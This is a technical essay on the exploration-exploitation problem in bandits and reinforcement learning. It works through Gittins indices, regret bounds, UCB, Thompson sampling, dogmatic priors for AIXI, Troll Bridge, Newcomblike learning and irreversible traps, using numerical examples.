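Most agents can get information about an action only by taking it and accepting the result. With several uncertain actions, the calculation above grows quickly, because the agent must consider every order in which it might try them and every possible result. John Gittins found a way to score each action separately, which was surprising. Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* repeats a story in which a distinguished researcher was asked what he would say if someone had solved the multi-armed bandit problem. He replied that it was not the kind of problem that could be solved.

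The Gittins index of an action is the highest average reward per round that the agent can get by taking that action for a while and stopping when it likes, with later rounds discounted in both the reward and the count of rounds:

index = max over stopping rules of E[discounted reward until stopping] / E[discounted number of rounds until stopping]

In the two-action example, the best stopping rule for the new action is to stop after one round if it pays 0 and never to stop if it pays 1. The expected discounted reward is 0.3 / (1 − γ). The expected discounted number of rounds is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 / (1 − γ). Dividing, and multiplying top and bottom by (1 − γ), gives:

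index = 0.3 / (1 − 0.7γ)

At γ = 0.9 this is 0.3 / 0.37, or about 0.81, although the new action's expected reward is only 0.3. The agent should therefore try the new action even if the known action gives a reward of 0.8.

The formula also gives the payoff λ at which the agent would be indifferent between taking the known action and trying the uncertain one. Trying the uncertain action once and then keeping the better of the two has value 0.3 + 0.7γλ, and setting this equal to λ gives the same formula.

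| γ | Value of trying once, when the known action pays 0.5 | Gittins index of the new action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.46 |
| 4/7 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.615 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.647 | 0.98 |

Gittins's theorem is that an agent maximises its expected discounted reward by always taking the action with the highest index. Suppose the agent has two independent new actions of the same kind. At γ = 0.9 it tries one, moves to the other if the first gives 0, and goes back to the known action only if both give 0. Having the second new action raises the value from 0.615 to 0.687. An endless supply of such actions would raise it to 0.81, which is the index of an untried action.

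Weber's proof imagines a gambler who pays a casino a fee each time he takes an action. An action's index is the fee at which he can just break even. When results push the index below the current fee, the casino lowers the fee to match, so the fee for each action never rises. No policy lets the gambler expect to win more than he pays in fees. He pays the most, in discounted terms, by always taking the action with the highest current fee, because this puts the largest fees first. If one action's successive fees are 10, 10, 9 and another's are 20, 15, 7, he pays them in the order 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7. He breaks even exactly with this policy, so his expected winnings equal the highest total of fees that any policy could reach.

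The index can favour an action that looks worse. Weber compares a drug with two successes and three failures with another that has six successes and seven failures. Starting from a uniform prior, the estimated success rates are 0.43 and 0.47. At γ = 0.9 the less tested drug nevertheless has a slightly higher index, and the next patient should get it. (The policy maximises discounted successes over the whole run of patients, which may be little comfort to that one.)

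### Where the index stops being optimal

The theorem covers more than coin-like actions. *General Gittins index processes in discrete time* (El Karoui and Karatzas, 1993) proves it for actions whose rewards may depend on their whole past. But it holds only if the discount factor is constant and each action stays exactly as it was while the agent uses another.

A fixed deadline violates this requirement. If the agent has only 100 rounds, each round it uses on one action leaves fewer rounds to use what it learns about the others. The requirement also fails if an action's results can change while the agent isn't taking it, as when a restaurant the agent hasn't visited lately hires a new cook.

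The index can also fail when actions carry information about each other. Suppose exactly one of ten new actions yields a reward of 1 every round, the others yield 0, and the agent has no idea which is the good one. The agent can also spend a round reading a manual, which yields 0 but identifies the good action. At γ = 0.9, reading the manual first has value 0.9, trying the new actions one by one has value 0.651, and the known action has value 0.5. But the manual's index is 0 because the index counts only the manual's own rewards, so an agent that follows the index never reads the manual.

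The index also requires a prior, and Sutton and Barto object that designers generally lack a reliable one. They add that neither the theory nor the computation seems to extend to reinforcement learning in general, where actions change the agent's situation. An agent could in principle plan exactly by considering every sequence of actions and results, but even with two actions and two possible rewards, 1,000 rounds give 2²⁰⁰⁰ sequences, so designers use simpler rules.

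### How much exploration low regret requires

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any rule with reliably low regret must keep trying actions that look bad. Their result covers every rule whose regret, on every problem in a given class, grows more slowly than any power of the number of rounds T. For large T, such a rule must take each inferior action at least about this many times:

ln T / D

D is the average information, in nats, that one use of the action gives against the possibility that it is the best. The lower bound on regret adds up, over all inferior actions, the minimum number of uses times the reward lost on each use.

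Suppose the new action in the noisy version of the example is bad. Each trial then gives, on average, 0.83 nats of evidence against its being good. Over 10,000 rounds, the rule needs about 11 trials, each of which loses 0.3, because a good action could produce the same run of failures by luck. After n trials, the chance of this is roughly e^(−0.83n). The loss from giving up on a good action is proportional to the number of rounds, T, so n must grow with the logarithm of T to keep the expected loss small.

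The agent has to use the worse action more often when the two actions have similar success rates. If the actions succeed 50 and 60 per cent of the time and the agent knows neither rate, D is only 0.020, and the agent needs to use the worse action about 450 times in 10,000 rounds. The bound doesn't apply to the basic two-action example, because one trial there rules out one of the two models.

The best policy for γ = 0.9 in the noisy version does not meet Lai and Robbins's condition. It abandons a good action a quarter of the time and then loses 0.3 in every later round, so its regret grows in proportion to T. It is still the best policy for γ = 0.9 because discounting gives little weight to the distant rounds in which that regret builds up.

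### Random exploration

The simplest rule, ε-greedy, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks at random among all actions. In the two-action example with ε = 0.1, the agent takes the new action in 5 per cent of rounds until it learns the action's reward, so it waits 20 rounds on average for the first trial. At γ = 0.9 the rule's value is 0.532, not much better than never trying the new action.

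The agent also never stops exploring. Even after it learns the new action's average reward, it takes the worse action in one round out of 20 and loses 25 per thousand rounds. With a constant ε, regret is therefore proportional to T. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proved in 2002 that regret grows logarithmically if ε falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of the current round. However, the designer must choose the constant of proportionality to suit the gap between the actions' average rewards, which nobody knows in advance.

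Sutton and Barto ran ε-greedy on the 2,000 ten-action problems described earlier, where the greedy rule often got stuck. With ε = 0.1, it usually found the best action early but never took it more than 91 per cent of the time. With ε = 0.01, it improved more slowly but would eventually have outperformed ε = 0.1. They note that noisier rewards would increase ε-greedy's advantage over the greedy rule, and that without noise the greedy rule might do better, provided it tries each action once.

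Random exploration does badly when a discovery takes sustained effort. In Lattimore and Hutter's harder example, "down" starts to yield a reward only after the agent has chosen it many times in a row. If an agent picks "down" at random in 5 per cent of rounds, the chance that any given round begins a run of ten is about one in ten trillion. Random exploration also tries actions already found worthless as often as promising ones.

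### Optimism and confidence bounds

Optimistic rules explore by treating an uncertain action as if it were about as good as it could plausibly be. If the agent is right, it has found a good action, and if not, it learns something. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, takes the action with the largest value of:

Qₜ(a) + c √(ln t / Nₜ(a))

Qₜ(a) is the action's average reward so far, Nₜ(a) is the number of times the agent has taken it, and c sets how much the agent explores. The agent tries every untried action first. The second term shrinks when the agent takes the action and grows slowly when the agent takes others, so the agent eventually returns to every action, but returns to poor ones less and less often.

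Auer and colleagues developed this version. For rewards between 0 and 1 and c = √2, they proved that expected regret after T rounds is at most a constant plus the sum of (8 ln T)/Δ over the inferior actions, where Δ is the gap between an action's mean reward and the best one. This bound grows logarithmically, as the Lai–Robbins bound does, but with a larger multiple. Sutton and Barto compared simple rules on ten-action problems and found that UCB did best overall, but that it was hard to extend to changing environments and to problems with very many situations.

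UCB wastes trials in the two-action example because its formula does not account for one trial being enough to show which action is better. With c = √2, the agent takes the worse action in about 36 of the first 1,000 rounds and loses about 18 in reward, only slightly less than the 25 it would lose with ε-greedy. After 10,000 rounds, though, it has lost about 31 with UCB, compared with about 250 with ε-greedy.

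Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, describe an optimistic agent that chooses among models of the possible environments. It picks the model that allows the highest reward, follows the best policy for that model until a result contradicts the model, and then picks again from the models that remain. In the two-action example, it tries the new action immediately and drops it if the reward is 0, which is the best policy at γ = 0.9. Sunehag and Hutter prove that the agent eventually acts optimally for any finite set of deterministic environments that includes the true one, and they bound the number of rounds in which it falls short of optimal by more than a given amount.

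But their agent ignores both probabilities and time. It would try the new action at γ = 0.5, where trying is a mistake, and also if the chance of success were one in a million. With a million such actions available, it might spend its whole useful life trying things that are very unlikely to work.

### Thompson sampling

In 1933 William Thompson proposed choosing each action with the probability that it is the best. An agent can do this by drawing one model at random from its posterior and taking the action that would be best if that model were true. It then updates the posterior on the result and draws again.

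In the two-action example, the agent draws the good model with probability 0.3 each round, so it takes 3.3 rounds on average to first try the new action. Its value at γ = 0.9 is 0.593. Without discounting, its total expected regret is 0.7 however long it runs, compared with 0.35 for an agent that tries the new action immediately.

Kaufmann, Korda and Munos proved in 2012 that, for actions that pay 0 or 1, Thompson sampling with a uniform prior matches the Lai–Robbins bound for large T. Russo and Van Roy later proved a bound on regret averaged over the prior, for rewards between 0 and 1:

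√(½ k H T)

Here k is the number of actions and H is the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about which action is best. For the two-action example over 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 25, so it is very loose when one trial resolves all the uncertainty.

A Thompson sampler never takes an action that is certain not to be the best, so it never reads the manual in the example with ten new actions. It tries them one at a time, which gives a value of 0.651 instead of 0.9. Like UCB, it doesn't account for how much time is left, and it will try the new action even in the last round, when the result is of no use.

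### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy proposed information-directed sampling in 2014 to deal with cases like the manual. For every action, the agent calculates the reward it expects to lose, compared with knowing the best action, and the information it expects to gain about which action is best. It then chooses the action, or the random mixture of actions, that minimises:

(expected loss)² / expected information gain

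Reading the manual costs 1 and gives 2.30 nats of information, so its ratio of squared cost to information is 0.43. Trying one of the ten new actions costs 0.9 on average and gives 0.33 nats, for a ratio of about 2.5. The agent reads the manual because that has the lower ratio.

In the two-action example, the known action has an expected loss of 0.15 and gives no information, while the new action has an expected loss of 0.35 and gives 0.61 nats. The ratio is smallest when the agent tries the new action with probability 0.75. This policy has value 0.611 at γ = 0.9.

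| Rule | Probability of trying the new action, each round until the first trial | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Never try | 0 | 0.500 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.532 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.30 | 0.593 |
| Information-directed sampling | 0.75 | 0.611 |
| Exact planning, or Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent | 1 | 0.615 |

The regret bound for Thompson sampling also holds for information-directed sampling, because the agent minimises the ratio that the proof depends on. Choosing an action this way can take a lot of computation when there are many actions, and the agent looks only one step ahead. Suppose the manual comes in two volumes, each containing a random number, and the last digit of their sum identifies the good action. One volume alone gives no information about which action is best, so the agent never opens either. It tries the new actions one by one, which is worth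 0.651, although reading both volumes would have been worth 0.81.

### Whether exploration is a separate aim

All of these rules add something to the pursuit of reward, such as a random choice, a bonus or a measure of information. A planner that could do the whole calculation would need no such addition. Write b for its current beliefs and b′ for its beliefs after the next result. Its value satisfies:

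V(b) = max over actions of [(1 − γ) × E(next reward) + γ × E(V(b′))]

This equation doesn't reward learning for its own sake; a result matters only because b′ may lead to better choices later. The planner tries the new action at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.5. It reads both volumes of the manual because it accounts in advance for what the second will add to the first. For this planner, exploration is exploitation over a longer horizon, and a curiosity bonus could only make it do worse by its own beliefs.

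An agent that looks only one round ahead compares the new action's expected reward of 0.3 with the known action's 0.5 and never explores. An exploration bonus added to the 0.3 can account for future rewards that the agent has not calculated. The right bonus is the new action's Gittins index minus its expected reward. At γ = 0.9 this is 0.81 − 0.3 = 0.51, and at γ = 0.5 it is 0.16, too small to justify a trial. The bonus in UCB is a crude substitute because it doesn't depend on γ.

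A doubtful prior is another reason to add exploration. If the agent gives the new action a probability p of being good, then at γ = 0.9 a trial is worthwhile only if p exceeds 1/11. If a designer carelessly sets p to 0.05 when 0.3 would have been right, the agent never tries the action, even though it plans perfectly. Sunehag and Hutter point out more generally that a Bayesian agent can fail to become optimal even with finitely many deterministic environments, all of which it considers possible.

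One reply is that a designer who doubts the prior should build that doubt into it, and exact planning is then the right policy again. We find this convincing in principle, but it helps only a designer who can say how the prior might be wrong. Guarantees like Sunehag and Hutter's hold whatever probabilities the designer would have assigned.

The guarantee lowers the agent's value in the noisy version of the example. For random environments, Sunehag and Hutter's agent discards a model once that model's probability of producing the history falls below a set fraction of the best model's. With that fraction at 0.05, the agent gives up on the new action when failures outnumber successes by three. It abandons a good action with probability 1/64, compared with 1/4 for the exact planner, but at γ = 0.9 its value is 0.508, compared with the planner's 0.539. A designer who trusts the figures of 0.3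 and 0.9 should prefer the planner, while one who doubts either figure has a reason to accept the lower value in exchange for the guarantee.

In the basic example with γ = 0.9, wrongly ignoring a good action also loses ten times as much as wrongly trying a bad one (0.5 versus 0.05). This favours exploring when in doubt, but only because a failed trial uses up a single round.

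## Wrong beliefs about actions the agent never takes

An agent corrects its overestimates by acting on them, but it tends to avoid the actions it underestimates, so those estimates stay too low. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's description of a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and never sat on a stove again, even a cold one. Denrell and March argue that people and organisations can look averse to risk and novelty merely because they repeat what has worked.

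In the two-action example with γ = 0.9, an agent that gives the new action less than a 1/11 chance of being good never tries it, and the known action's results never change that belief. The general threshold is (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which falls to 1/101 at γ = 0.99. Many pessimistic agents would therefore try the new action if they were more patient, but for any fixed γ below 1, some remain under the threshold.

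### Why low estimates last

The effect can appear even when the agent doesn't avoid an action completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who samples an action twice, with payoffs drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the first two payoffs average above 0, the learner takes ten more samples, and otherwise only one more. The average of all the learner's samples is −0.141 in expectation, and it is negative for about 59 per cent of learners.

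The bias arises because a learner takes fewer samples after a bad start, so bad early payoffs keep more weight in the final average than good ones. When the true mean payoff is 0, a learner whose first two payoffs average 1 takes ten more samples, which bring the expected final average down to 1/6. A learner whose first two payoffs average −1 takes only one more, and the expected final average is −2/3.

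Denrell proves that the bias disappears on average for Bayesian learners, who take the number of samples into account, because the mean belief across learners equals the mean of the prior. But when the prior and the payoffs are normally distributed, and learners sample more after good results, most learners still end up with beliefs below that mean.

The noisy version of the two-action example has the same pattern. Suppose many agents, each with its own new action, follow the best policy at γ = 0.9, which is to give up as soon as failures outnumber successes. They end up as follows:

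| What happened | Share of agents | Final probability that the action is good |
|---|---|---|
| The action was bad and the agent gave it up | 70% | 0.097 |
| The action was good and the agent gave it up | 7.5% | 0.097 |
| The action was good and the agent kept it | 22.5% | close to 1 |

The average belief is still 0.3, but more than three-quarters of the agents finish with beliefs well below that. The agents that gave up are also well calibrated. Each thinks there is about a one in ten chance that it abandoned a good action, and about one in ten of them did. The hot stove effect therefore doesn't require faulty reasoning. The agents that are wrong could find out only by trying the action again, and given their beliefs, that isn't worth doing.

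*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that, for many standard bandit algorithms, an action's average reward so far tends to be too low. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) limits this result to an action and a stopping time fixed in advance. If the experimenter stops when an action is doing well, or reports on whichever action looks best, the bias can be upward, as with the optimizer's curse. An agent's records can therefore make its favourite action look too good and the neglected actions look too bad at the same time.

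Slower learning gives some protection. Denrell and March found that learners choose risky and new activities more often when they adapt slowly or imprecisely, or recall past results less reliably. But they also stay longer with alternatives that really are poor. An agent in the noisy example makes the same trade-off when it waits for several more failures than successes before giving up.

### What a Bayesian agent is guaranteed to learn

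A precise version of this asymmetry holds for AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI has a prior over every environment a computer could simulate and plans perfectly with it, which no real machine could do. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, restate Hutter's earlier theorem that, as AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value with probability 1. This result, called on-policy convergence, doesn't cover AIXI's estimates for policies it doesn't follow.

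An agent that always takes the known action satisfies the theorem perfectly, since it expects a reward of 0.5 every round and gets it. But it may be missing half of the available reward, so accurate forecasts of an agent's own results are weak evidence that it has chosen well.

Leike and Hutter note an important exception. In ergodic environments, where the agent can always get back to where it was, a Bayes-optimal agent approaches the best possible behaviour if it looks further and further ahead as it ages. The two-action example suggests why. Its threshold, (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), approaches 0 as γ approaches 1, so an agent whose horizon keeps growing will eventually try any action it gives a positive chance of being good.

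With a fixed horizon, even a sensible prior can lead an agent to stop exploring too early. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always pays 1/2. The other either pays 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or pays 0 forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the case where the second action pays 0 forever, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i, counting from 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

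The chance that the second action pays from the very first step is 1/4. If the agent tries it then, and goes back to the first action for good after a failure, the value is:

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

This beats the 0.5 from never trying, so a Bayes-optimal agent must explore at some point. Now suppose it tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0. That result rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability of "forever" rises to 102/103. A later trial is worth at most:

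102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

Here 0.45 is what the agent gets if it wastes one round and then returns to the first action. Since 0.455 is less than 0.5, the agent never explores again. Waiting doesn't help, because the first action gives a reward of 1/2 under every model, so taking it doesn't change the probabilities. If the second action starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent never gets them.

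Exploration would end even if the failure came at step 8 instead of step 100. After a failure at step m, the remaining chance that the action will ever yield a reward is 1/(m + 3), by the same form of calculation as the one behind the 1/11 threshold, and at step 8 this chance falls to 1/11. Cohen and colleagues think stopping can be reasonable, since they also show that an agent that keeps trying everything will eventually destroy or incapacitate itself where that is possible.

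### Priors that rule out exploration

The agents so far stopped exploring because a trial would probably waste a round. Believing that a trial would ruin every later round is a much stronger deterrent. We can add a third model to the two-action example, in which using the new action once makes both actions yield 0 forever. If this model has probability h, and "good" and "bad" share the rest in their old proportions, then trying the new action at γ = 0.9 has value (1 − h) × 0.615.

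If h is 0.2, this comes to 0.492, so the agent stays with the known action. That action pays 0.5 under all three models, so h remains 0.2 however long the agent lives. Greater patience no longer guarantees that the agent will try the new action. As γ approaches 1, the value of trying it approaches (1 − h) × 0.65, so an agent with h above about 0.23 never tries it at any γ.

Leike and Hutter prove a general version of this, using what they call a dogmatic prior. For any policy π that a computer could carry out, they construct an environment that behaves just like AIXI's original mixture of models as long as the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from π. They call this outcome hell. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε can be any small number.

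While the agent follows π, the hell environment and the original mixture make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative probabilities. After rescaling, the hell environment keeps probability 1/(1 + ε) and the original mixture keeps ε/(1 + ε). Rewards are at most 1, so any departure from π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. With ε = 0.1, the hell environment has a probability of about 0.91, and the agent follows π as long as it expects more than 0.1.

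The policy π can be very bad. Leike and Hutter describe a task in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that predicts only a third of the bits correctly, while random guessing would get half right. An agent that maximizes only the present round's reward is immune, because a threat about later rounds doesn't affect its choices.

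This is surprising because the same prior causes little trouble for pure prediction. A universal prior gives shorter programs higher probability, so it depends on the choice of reference machine, which is roughly the programming language. Changing the machine changes the total number of errors in predicting a fixed sequence of bits by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no such result holds for acting. A predictor gets full feedback, so the evidence tests every model, but the hell model makes no false prediction until the agent disobeys.

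Pareto optimality is a standard of good behaviour that doesn't depend on the prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI meets this standard, but so does every other policy once the class includes all computable environments, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards following it and penalises deviating from it.

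*Musings on Exploration*, an essay on decision theory, argues that the unfounded fears a dogmatic prior creates are unlikely to matter much in practice. A law of nature that applies only when the agent takes one particular action needs a longer program to describe, so a prior that favours short programs penalises it. The hell model also has to match the ordinary one on every other test. In the two-action example, a three-bit penalty gives h = 1/9, which is low enough for the agent to try the new action, but a two-bit penalty gives h = 0.2, which is too high.

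This reply is weak because the number of bits depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine doesn't solve this, because the standard machine must still be chosen. The problem also isn't limited to AIXI. Leike later extended the proof to classes that don't contain the mixture itself. The extended proof pairs each environment with a twin that differs only in sending disobedient agents to hell, and gives the twin much more weight. The third model in the two-action example is such a twin.

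A designer can make an agent explore regardless of how much it expects to gain from exploring. An agent called BayesExp explores this way, and its average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero under any universal prior. It achieves this partly by taking actions that it expects to be very dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward.

### When the agent can predict its own choice

Every model so far has stated what each action would do, whether or not the agent takes it. An agent that reasons about a world containing its own program may have no such statement to rely on. It might estimate an action's results by conditioning on the action:

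P(result | action) = P(result and action) / P(action)

If the agent is sure that it won't take the action, the right side is 0/0. The agent can then believe anything about what would follow from the action without breaking the rules of probability.

The five-and-ten problem shows how an agent can go wrong about an action it never takes, even with no uncertainty about the payoffs. An agent can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note. It knows its own program, and it chooses by searching for proofs about how much money each choice yields. Suppose it proves "If I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0." It then takes the five. Because it doesn't take the ten, "if I take the ten I get 0" is true in ordinary logic, where any "if" statement with a false first part counts as true.

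The agent can find such a proof without any error in its logic. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. Let X be the sentence about the notes. If X were provable and the agent found that proof first, it would take the five, which would make X true. So the condition of the theorem holds, X is provable, and the agent takes the five.

The same thing can happen with probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the statements of a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and refines these probabilities over time. An agent using this algorithm could become nearly certain that it won't take the ten, and keep a bad estimate of what taking it would bring because no result ever corrects the estimate.

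The usual fix is forced exploration, and *Musings on Exploration* describes two forms. An agent that uses probabilities takes any action whose probability has fallen too low. An agent that uses proofs can follow the "chicken rule", under which it immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. If its logic is consistent, it never finds such a proof, so the rule never forces an action. The argument about the notes then fails, because the agent can't prove in advance that it will leave the ten.

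Forced exploration keeps the probability of every action above zero so that the formula gives an answer. It is therefore supposed to help even in a single round, unlike exploration in a bandit problem.

The answer may still be poor, because the formula divides by the action's probability and so magnifies any error in the numerator. If the agent takes an action with probability 0.01, an error of 0.003 in the joint probability becomes an error of 0.3 in the conditional probability. In the two-action example, an error of that size could easily reverse the choice.

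### Troll Bridge

A stronger objection is that exploring may change the result. In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent gets a payoff of 0.5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 1 for crossing safely. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if and only if the agent crosses because of its exploration step.

An agent that starts out pessimistic crosses only when it explores, so every crossing it sees ends in an explosion. It wrongly concludes that crossing yields 0, and more data makes it more confident of this. If it explores by crossing in 5 per cent of rounds, it averages 0.475 per round. This is less than it would get by never exploring, and half the 0.95 it would get by crossing on purpose in all the other rounds.

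*Musings on Exploration* replies that the environment is unfair. The troll could equally punish an agent for crossing because of an optimism bonus or the high value of the information. In the comments, a reader points out that even Thompson sampling is vulnerable, and the writer agrees that a troll could punish any crossing that the agent doesn't rank as its best action. Controlled experiments work because the result doesn't depend on the reason for the action, but the troll makes it depend on that reason. It seems reasonable not to demand that a learner perform well there.

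That reply is less convincing for a second version of the problem, whose results Demski credits to Sam Eisenstat in *Troll Bridge*. In this version, the agent reasons by proof, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the rules of arithmetic are inconsistent. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. If it crossed anyway, it must also have proved that crossing was the better choice, so arithmetic would be inconsistent and the bridge would blow up. So if "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable, and the agent does not cross.

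In this version, nothing prevents the agent from crossing safely. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* uses this to separate the two cases. If the first troll is strengthened to punish every crossing made without a record of earlier successes, no agent can cross profitably, and an agent that doesn't cross isn't making a mistake. In the proof version, there is a strong intuition that the agent could cross safely, so its reasoning seems to be at fault.

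The same essay considers letting the agent reason more loosely, so that a proof doesn't fully determine its beliefs. This can block the argument, but it is an uncomfortable solution because improving the agent's logic would then make its decisions worse. It is also unclear how widely the problem applies. *passing troll bridge* reports that the corresponding proof for agents built on logical induction looked doubtful, and that such an agent might be able to cross.

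### Results that depend on the policy

A predictor that can't tell when the agent is exploring causes a different error. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a second one that always contains a small prize. A predictor has already put a large prize in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues set the large prize at 10 and the small prize at 5. Their predictor knows the probability the agent's policy gives each action, but not which action the agent will take.

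If the agent takes one box with probability p, the payoffs are:

- one box: 10p on average
- both boxes: 5 + 10p on average
- the whole policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

Taking both boxes is better by 5 at every p, yet the policy's value rises with p. An agent that takes one box in 95 per cent of rounds gets 9.75 on average. From its exploratory rounds, it correctly learns that taking both boxes pays more. When it acts on this and takes both boxes in 95 per cent of rounds, the predictor adjusts and the average falls to 5.25. Each estimate is accurate for the policy the agent was following at the time, but the agent has learned only what it would get by deviating occasionally, which differs from what it gets by always deviating.

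Bell and colleagues give a more practical case, in which a self-driving car switches at random between careful and aggressive driving. Careful driving may do well while other drivers don't know which style the car is using that day. But once they learn that such cars always drive carefully, they cut in front of them and refuse to give way. Switching at random therefore doesn't measure how a car fares when everyone knows its policy.

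Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate each action's value and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such an agent settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is among the best available, given that the agent is following that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy in this sense is to take both boxes, which is the worst policy.

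An agent that explores too little can do better here. If it settles on one box and stops trying both, it never learns that both would pay more, so it keeps collecting 10. In the two-action example, the same kind of ignorance about an avoided action hurt the agent badly.

Some learners never settle. In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to the one where he predicts the agent will be. If escaping pays 10 and dying pays 0, the best policy is to choose each city half the time, which averages 5. An ε-greedy agent can't do this because it always favours one city. If it picks the other in only 5 per cent of rounds, it averages 0.95. It soon estimates that the neglected city is safer and switches to favouring that one, and then the cycle repeats.

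Softmax agents favour an action more strongly the higher its estimated value. In tests on a variant of the problem where the best policy chooses one city two-thirds of the time, they reliably found that policy if they became greedy slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which softmax agents almost surely never converge. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss counts ten times as much as a win, simulated agents kept moving between actions in ever longer cycles, though Bell and colleagues could not prove that this must happen.

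One remedy is to learn the value of whole policies instead of single actions. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would then compare a value of 10 for always taking one box with a value of 5 for always taking both. But there are far more policies than actions, and Bell and colleagues leave open how practical this remedy would be.

### Testing hypotheses by their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid asking what reward an untaken action would have brought. Their agent faces a long series of decisions, and in each one it picks an option and estimates its reward. The agent also has a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis recommends an option and gives a number, called a promise, for the reward that will follow.

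The theory requires that the agent's estimates not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. It also requires the agent to have evidence for rejecting any hypothesis that keeps predicting a higher reward for its recommended action than the agent's own estimate. The agent gets this evidence by taking the recommended action in some rounds and keeping a running total of actual rewards minus predicted rewards. To go on rejecting the hypothesis forever, the agent must test it infinitely often, and the total must fall without limit.

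Oesterheld and colleagues show that a computer can meet both demands by holding an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a budget and bids the reward it predicts, or its whole budget if that is smaller. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that predicts accurately breaks even, and one that keeps overestimating runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to an infinite amount, so even a hypothesis with a terrible record can eventually bid enough to be tested again.

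In the two-action example, the hypothesis "take the known action, promise 0.5" always breaks even. If the new action is good, the hypothesis "take the new action, promise 1" makes a profit the first time it wins an auction and can then afford to win nearly every round. If the new action is bad, that hypothesis loses its whole bid on each test, and it must bid a little over 0.5 to win. With an allowance of 1/n in round n, it receives about 9.8 over the first 10,000 rounds, enough for about 20 tests. The agent finds a good action even if its designer thought the chance was one in a hundred, and even under a threat of hell.

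The approach also handles a problem on which ordinary decision theory fails. One option always pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this very problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew what both options would pay would know its own choice and then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. An agent that meets the two demands learns to take the first option in almost every round, because the second has paid 0 whenever the agent took it. Standard regret would count a loss of 1/2 in each of those rounds because the second option "would have paid" 1, although the agent could not have received that 1 by choosing differently.

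Suppose one option gives a reward of at least a certain amount whenever the agent takes it, and the agent can identify that option and amount with its limited computing power. Then the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that the agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Their conclusion relies on a predictor that foresees the agent's actual choice in every round, including rounds when the agent is testing an option. In Bell and colleagues' version, the box may be empty even when the agent takes only that box, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

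The theory guarantees good results only in the limit, which is little help to an agent that discounts future rewards with γ = 0.9. It also doesn't determine how two such agents will play the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. They may learn either to cooperate or to betray each other. Finally, the theory counts only the immediate reward from each decision, so a failed test loses at most one round's payoff. If decisions can have lasting effects, an agent that kept testing every hypothesis would also test the ones whose recommendations ruin all the rounds that follow.

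## Exploring when some mistakes cannot be undone

In the two-action example, a failed trial loses one round's reward, and the agent then returns to the known action. Now suppose that some bad new actions lead to a trap, a situation that the agent can never leave and in which good results are out of reach. With probability q, trying the new action once makes both actions give a reward of 0 forever. The new action is still good with probability 0.3, so it is bad without leading to a trap with probability 0.7 − q.

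Trying the new action once and then keeping the better action has value:

0.3 × 1 + (0.7 − q) × 0.5γ + q × 0

This exceeds 0.5, the value of never trying, when q is below 0.7 − 0.4/γ. At γ = 0.9 the limit is about 0.256, at γ = 0.99 it is about 0.296, and as γ approaches 1 it approaches 0.3. For a very patient agent, a good action adds 0.5 to nearly every round and a trap takes 0.5 away, so a trial pays only if the good action is likelier than the trap. Patience alone doesn't justify the risk. (The limit for the hell model in the previous section was about 0.23, because that model took probability from the good case as well as the bad one.)

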